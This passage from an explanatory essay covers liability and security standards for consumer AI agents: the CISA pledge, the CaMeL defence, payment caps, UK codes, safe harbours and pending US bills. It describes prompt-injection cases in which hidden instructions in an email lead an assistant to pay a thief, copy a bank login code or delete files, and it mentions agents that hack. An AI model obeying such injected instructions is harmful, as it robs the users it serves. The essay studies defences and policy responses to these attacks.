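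The list of signatories has kept growing. CISA later counted more than 250 companies, and *CISA Pledge Adds Vendor Review Signal*, a blog post by the security firm Bright Defense, put the number at 367 in 2026. Meanwhile, the government's commitment has weakened. Two officials who had led the programme left CISA in April 2025, and the agency lost about a third of its staff that year. In January 2026 the White House budget office withdrew a rule requiring federal agencies to collect statements from their software suppliers confirming secure development practices, though agencies can still ask for them.

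### Which goals fit an AI agent?

CISA wrote the pledge for ordinary software. Most of the goals have some equivalent for the consumer's assistant, but the third causes real difficulty.

| Goal | Equivalent for an assistant that reads email and pays bills |
|---|---|
| Multi-factor authentication | A confirmation step that the assistant can't complete itself |
| No default passwords | Narrow permissions when the customer first installs it |
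| Removing a class of vulnerability | None for prompt injection, though the vendor can remove some of its effects |
| Installing updates | Easy if the vendor runs the assistant on its own servers |
| Letting outsiders report flaws | The same, if the policy covers attacks on the model's judgement |
| Publishing vulnerability records | Possible, but nobody has settled what counts as one vulnerability |
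| Evidence of break-ins | Logs of what the assistant read, did and asked the user to approve |

Even the easy goals need some care. An assistant that can read the consumer's inbox can also read a login code that her bank sends by email. If the thief's instructions tell it to start a transfer and copy the code, the code provides no protection. The confirmation has to go somewhere the assistant can't reach, such as the bank's app on her phone.

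The third goal assumes that a maker can change how it writes software so that a type of mistake becomes nearly impossible. Programmers have done this with SQL injection, but a language model can't reliably separate instructions from data, so a vendor couldn't keep a promise to eliminate prompt injection.

But it can eliminate some of the consequences. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) describes a system called CaMeL that puts the separation outside the model. One model sees only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. A second model reads the emails but has no tools, so it can extract an invoice amount but can't pay anyone. Ordinary software then runs the program, tracks where each piece of information came from, and blocks uses that a written policy forbids. For instance, a policy could forbid payments to an account number found in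 a stranger's email unless the consumer approves.

CaMeL completed 77% of a standard set of agent tasks with this protection, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, which is a modest loss of usefulness for a much stronger guarantee. But somebody still has to write good policies, and the system can't detect fake invoices. It also works poorly when users want the agent to follow instructions in an email, such as a list of payments from their accountant.

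### Designing for the failure

Under secure by design, a vendor that can't guarantee its check will work has to plan for the check to fail. A rule Meta proposed for this in 2025 would allow an agent without human supervision at most two of these abilities in one session: reading material from untrusted sources, accessing private data or sensitive systems, and changing things or communicating with the outside world. The consumer's assistant has all three, so under this rule it should not run unsupervised.

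Removing one capability would make the assistant much less useful, but the vendor can limit the losses the combination can cause. Suppose the assistant can send new payees no more than €200 a day in total without confirmation in the bank's app, and deleted photographs remain recoverable for 30 days. If the vendor detects an attack within a day, one bypass costs the consumer at most €200 instead of €5,500. For the vendor with 500 successful attacks a year, losses fall from €2.75 million to at most €100,000, even though the classifier is no better. The cap has to apply to the daily total, because a thief could get around a €200 limit per transfer by ordering 20 transfers.

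Under this approach, customers also need test results that show both how often a vendor's classifier fails and how much the assistant can lose each time, so publishing only the failure rate is not enough.

### How a promise gains legal force

Nobody can sue a company just for missing one of the pledge's goals. But a promise can have legal consequences if the company uses it to win customers, a court treats it as evidence of reasonable care, or someone writes it into a contract.

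The FTC can act against a company whose statements are likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to them. In 2020 it settled charges that Zoom had overstated the encryption of its video calls. The settlement gave users no money, though some were paid through a separate class action. At a Senate hearing on 30 September 2026, the law professor Paul Ohm said the ban on deceptive practices and state tort law already provide a basis for holding AI companies accountable, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). California's case against OpenAI relies partly on a similar theory.

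A company's promise that its assistant asks before every payment to a new payee is much easier to prove false than a promise to make a "good-faith effort". In 2024 a federal judge dismissed most of the Securities and Exchange Commission's securities case against the software company SolarWinds, but let it continue over a statement on the company's website that allegedly exaggerated its security controls. The commission dropped the case in 2025, so even a specific false statement may go unpunished if the regulator stops pursuing it.

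In a negligence case, the consumer could use the pledge to show what careful companies do. If hundreds of software makers promise to keep useful logs, a vendor without any will struggle to argue that logging is an unusual burden. A vendor that signed the pledge also has trouble denying it knew about the problem. But the pledge doesn't mention payment limits or hidden instructions, so it would help her more with the missing records than with the missing confirmation step. A court also wouldn't treat the pledge as conclusive, since companies sometimes promise more than reasonable care requires.

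Contract is the most direct of these routes for a customer with bargaining power. Bright Defense points out that the list of signatories doesn't prove that any product is secure, but gives buyers a reason to ask for evidence. A large company can negotiate to have the vendor's answers written into the contract as warranties, but the photography studio has to accept the standard form, which may well exclude any promise the vendor made elsewhere.

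The same analysis applies to the accord that AI executives signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) lists the participants as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Nvidia. The companies promised to set up internal controls and oversight teams, hire outside auditors, and let an independent committee examine the auditors' findings. Trump called the accord "morally binding". If a signatory advertises outside audits but has none, the FTC could treat that as deception, but the accord gives consumers no claim of their own.

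Two weeks earlier, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and a coalition of other groups had written to Senate leaders that voluntary transparency would keep falling short without binding federal standards. One way to set such standards is to hold companies to safety plans they write themselves. The draft Great American AI Act would require the largest developers to publish and follow their own plans to address catastrophic risks or face civil penalties, according to *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. Such a plan would probably not cover a household assistant's payment check.

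### The UK's code of practice

The UK government published a voluntary Software Security Code of Practice in May 2025 for companies that sell software to other organisations. Its 14 principles cover secure design and development, protection of the systems used to build the software, deployment and maintenance, and communication with customers. A senior person in the company must take responsibility for meeting them.

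The code describes how a company should work, whereas CISA's pledge focuses on progress on particular results. For an agent vendor, the most useful provisions are probably those on testing before release, assessing the risks of third-party components, and telling customers about significant incidents. A vendor could follow all 14 principles and still let its assistant pay strangers without asking the user, because the code leaves specific product features to the vendor's judgement. The UK published a separate voluntary code on the cybersecurity of AI in January 2025, which covers attacks on models more directly.

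The UK has binding rules for connected consumer devices. ITPro's *Nearly 70 software vendors sign up to CISA’s cyber resilience program* compares the pledge with the Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act, which bans default passwords on smart devices. A smart speaker sold in Britain must therefore meet legal security requirements that don't apply to an assistant sold only as software. Following either British code doesn't protect a company from being sued.

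### The 2023 strategy and its safe harbour

In March 2023, the Biden administration's National Cybersecurity Strategy called for legislation that would make software companies liable when they fail to take reasonable precautions, and would stop those with market power from fully disclaiming liability by contract. The strategy placed responsibility on whoever is most able to prevent harm. It excluded end users and the volunteers who write open-source components that companies put into commercial products.

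The administration acknowledged that even the best security programmes can't prevent every vulnerability, so it also proposed a safe harbour, which would protect companies from liability if they met a stated standard. The standard would draw on existing guidance, such as the secure development framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and would change as practice improved. Congress never passed such a law. The Trump administration's cyber strategy, published in March 2026, puts more emphasis on reducing the burden of regulation.

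Jim Dempsey's *Standards for Software Liability* (2024) sets out in more detail how the idea could work, using three elements. The first is a floor, a list of features that no careful company would include in a product, such as a password written permanently into the code. A company would be liable if one of these features caused harm. Second, for other flaws, courts would ask whether the design was defective, much as they do for physical products. The third is the safe harbour, which a company that followed demanding development practices could claim for flaws that are hard to detect, but never for a failure to meet the floor.

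Derek Bambauer and Melanie Teplinsky proposed a similar design in *Shields Up for Software* (2023). It would protect companies that follow the best practices and impose automatic liability for the worst ones, which they call an "inverse safe harbor". Under both designs, juries would less often have to decide from scratch what counted as reasonable security. The dispute would then shift to who writes the lists of best and worst practices, a process in which large companies have more influence than individuals who lose files such as photographs.

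Some US states already have safe harbours for data breaches. A 2018 Ohio law, for example, gives businesses that maintain a recognised cybersecurity programme a defence against tort claims that their inadequate security caused a breach. In 2025, Senator Cynthia Lummis proposed immunity for AI developers when licensed professionals, such as doctors and lawyers, use their products. PYMNTS reports that a developer would qualify only if it published a model card (a description of the model's abilities and limits) and key design specifications. The proposal relies on trained users who can read these documents and judge the output. It wouldn't suit consumers, because a model card would do little to help them when their assistant reads a malicious email.

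### What the vendor would have to show

Suppose a US safe harbour along Dempsey's lines covered AI agents. To use it against the consumer, the vendor might have to prove that:

1. The assistant had none of the listed bad features, such as the power to permanently delete files or pay new recipients without confirmation.
2. The vendor had tested the assistant against current attacks, including attackers who adapt to its defences.
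3. It had fixed or contained the weaknesses that it and outsiders found.
4. All of this was true of the version she was using on the day of the attack.

On the original facts, the vendor fails the first requirement and gets no protection, however good its classifier is. The main advantage of a floor is that a court can check the assistant's permissions without deciding whether 0.5% is an acceptable failure rate.

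A regulator might also want to set a maximum failure rate. By the rule of thumb used earlier for small samples, a vendor would need about 600 test attacks without a single success to show a rate below 0.5%. Even then, the result would hold only for attacks like those in the test. A safe harbour that relied only on paperwork would also serve the public poorly, because a vendor can follow every recommended step and still end up with an assistant that is easy to deceive.

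Suppose the vendor qualifies for the safe harbour. Its confirmation step stops 400 of the 500 thefts, and deleted photographs can be restored free of charge, but 100 customers still approve a fraudulent payment and lose €4,000 each. Under the safe harbour, none of the 100 receives compensation. They would probably lose an ordinary negligence case too, because the vendor took reasonable care, so the safe harbour makes less difference to them than it appears to. A safe harbour most hurts people with a doubtful case that a jury might have accepted or the vendor might have settled.

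Lawmakers could protect careful vendors and still compensate these victims. Their losses total €400,000, or €4 a year for each of the vendor's 100,000 customers. A small charge on every subscription could pay for a fund from which victims would claim without proving fault. The US has run a similar fund for vaccine injuries since the 1980s, financed by a tax of 75 cents per dose for each disease the vaccine prevents. A fund for AI agents would be harder to run, because people could pay a friend and report the payment as a theft, and checking each claim would require reliable logs.

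A US safe harbour wouldn't affect a claim under the EU Product Liability Directive, so a European consumer could still seek her €1,500 if the photographs had been destroyed.

### The bills in Congress

Members of Congress have proposed several ways to deal with harm from AI agents. None of the following proposals had become law by early December 2026.

| Proposal | Effect on liability | Status |
|---|---|---|
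| AI LEAD Act | Lets victims sue developers and some deployers | In Senate committee since September 2025 |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Covers developers and operators of agents that hack | Introduced by 1 October 2026 |
| CLAIM Act | Makes it easier for outsiders to sue developers | Draft, October 2026 |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | None directly, but sets security standards | Introduced in the House, September 2026 |
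| Great American AI Act | Penalties for large developers that don't follow their safety plans | Draft, June 2026 |
| Lummis bill | Protects developers whose products professionals use | Introduced in 2025 |

The AI LEAD Act, from Democrat Dick Durbin and Republican Josh Hawley, would do the most for the consumer. It would let her sue a developer for careless design, inadequate warnings, breach of an express promise, or a product so defective that it is unreasonably dangerous. According to Congress Docket's *A bill to establish legal standards for advanced artificial intelligence products*, the last of these covers foreseeable misuse as well as normal use, so a customer who rewords a refused request might still have a claim. To win on careless design, she would have to prove that a reasonable alternative was feasible, and a payment limit is a good candidate.

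The bill would also help the photography studio. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's section-by-section summary of the *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, it covers harm to businesses and makes contract terms unenforceable if they unreasonably limit liability. A €360 liability cap on a product that can empty a bank account would be an obvious term to challenge.

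But the studio could end up worse off if the vendor went bankrupt. The bill allows a deployer to be held liable to the same extent as a developer that is insolvent or beyond the court's reach, so the studio's clients could claim from the studio everything the vendor would have owed them. The studio could seek reimbursement from the vendor, but a bankrupt company is unlikely to pay. The bill's definition of a deployer also includes someone who uses an AI system for personal purposes. Read literally, that definition might make the consumer liable in place of a bankrupt vendor if the assistant deleted her sister's photographs. The sister would benefit, but the consumer would bear the cost of the vendor's insolvency despite having little control over the product.

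As of August 2026, PolicyRisk's *AI LEAD Act* still listed the bill as introduced. The Illinois General Assembly's proposed *Artificial Intelligence Design Requirements Act* uses much the same rules for developers and deployers.

Hawley's newer bill, with the Democrat Chris Murphy, deals with agents that break into computers. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, reports that it would make both operators and developers criminally and civilly liable. According to a Taiwanese news report, *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), a developer would be liable if it lacked reasonable safeguards and knew, or should have known, that its agent could hack. Such a rule would remove an obstacle in the lawsuits over Hugging Face, where plaintiffs have to show that somebody at OpenAI knew about the break-in. The "should have known" standard is easier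 to defend for compensation than for prison sentences, because criminal law rarely punishes people for what they merely should have known. Ohm also told the Senate that the need to prove intent could limit the use of hacking laws, and encouraged Congress to adopt strict liability for AI developers.

The Stop Rogue AI Act would instead have NIST write standards to help organisations find every agent on their systems, verify who built it, detect prompt injection and cut off its access at any time, according to *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (2026), from Rep. Josh Gottheimer's office. Federal agencies and contractors would have to build these safeguards into how they buy and use agents. The standards would also cover tamper-proof logs, Axios reports in *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026). The bill doesn't specify who pays when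 an agent causes a loss, but a national standard could become strong evidence of reasonable care in a negligence case, and a future safe harbour could adopt it. NIST has already started an initiative on standards for AI agents, the National Law Review reports, so some of this may happen without the bill.

Other proposals would affect the consumer less directly. A draft bill from Senator Mark Warner would create an FTC registry of trusted agents and require those agents to act in the user's best interest (Senator Warner's office, 2026). If that became a legal duty, it might help the consumer get round the economic loss rule. Another bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require companies to preserve forensic records after certain incidents, according to Rep. Lieu's office. Senate negotiators have also discussed a duty of care for AI developers, but *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI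 firms to mitigate known major risks* (Rozen, 2026) describes it as aimed at catastrophic risks, which do not include a loss like her missing €4,000.

The pending bills will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then control both houses. Representative Lori Trahan plans to pursue legislation on companies' responsibility for harmful AI systems, according to Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026). *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reported in October that her draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers. That could help a US customer in the same position as the one bumped from the Australian fitness class. President Trump has repeatedly dismissed calls for mandatory AI rules and could veto such a bill, and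 overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses. Supporters might do better by attaching a liability rule to a routine bill that Congress must pass each year.

### Industry's objections

Nobody can write perfect software, so strict liability for every bug would make companies pay for flaws they couldn't have avoided. This long-standing objection to software liability doesn't apply to a minimum standard that only prohibits known bad practices, because vendors can avoid those. For example, a vendor can easily avoid giving an assistant the power to permanently erase photographs, even though it can't prevent every successful prompt injection.

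Opponents of regulation also worry about competition. At the September hearing, Republican senators Rick Scott and Joni Ernst stressed the need to keep up with China, Roll Call reports. The AI LEAD Act partly addresses this concern by requiring foreign developers, before they offer an AI system in the US, to appoint a representative there who can receive lawsuits. A Chinese company selling to American households would then face the same claims as an American one. The rule would be much harder to enforce against a foreign developer that publishes a model for anyone to download and has no business in the US.

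The Drug & Device Law Blog (2025) makes the more technical objection that the bill's findings seem to draw on chatbot lawsuits in which no court had yet decided liability. Congress could write a bad rule by assuming that the plaintiffs are right. But waiting for rulings also has a drawback, because many of these cases will settle, and settlements don't establish what later vendors should build.

Small companies have perhaps the best reason to complain, because they may not be able to afford the testing and documentation that a safe harbour requires. The protection could then go mainly to large firms that were able to defend themselves anyway. Lawmakers could reduce this problem by keeping the minimum requirements few and cheap to meet. A company without a research department can still make its agent ask before paying a new recipient and keep deleted files for a month. The expensive tests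 could depend on what the agent can do, so that a start-up whose assistant only drafts letters wouldn't need the same evidence as one whose assistant holds the customer's bank login.
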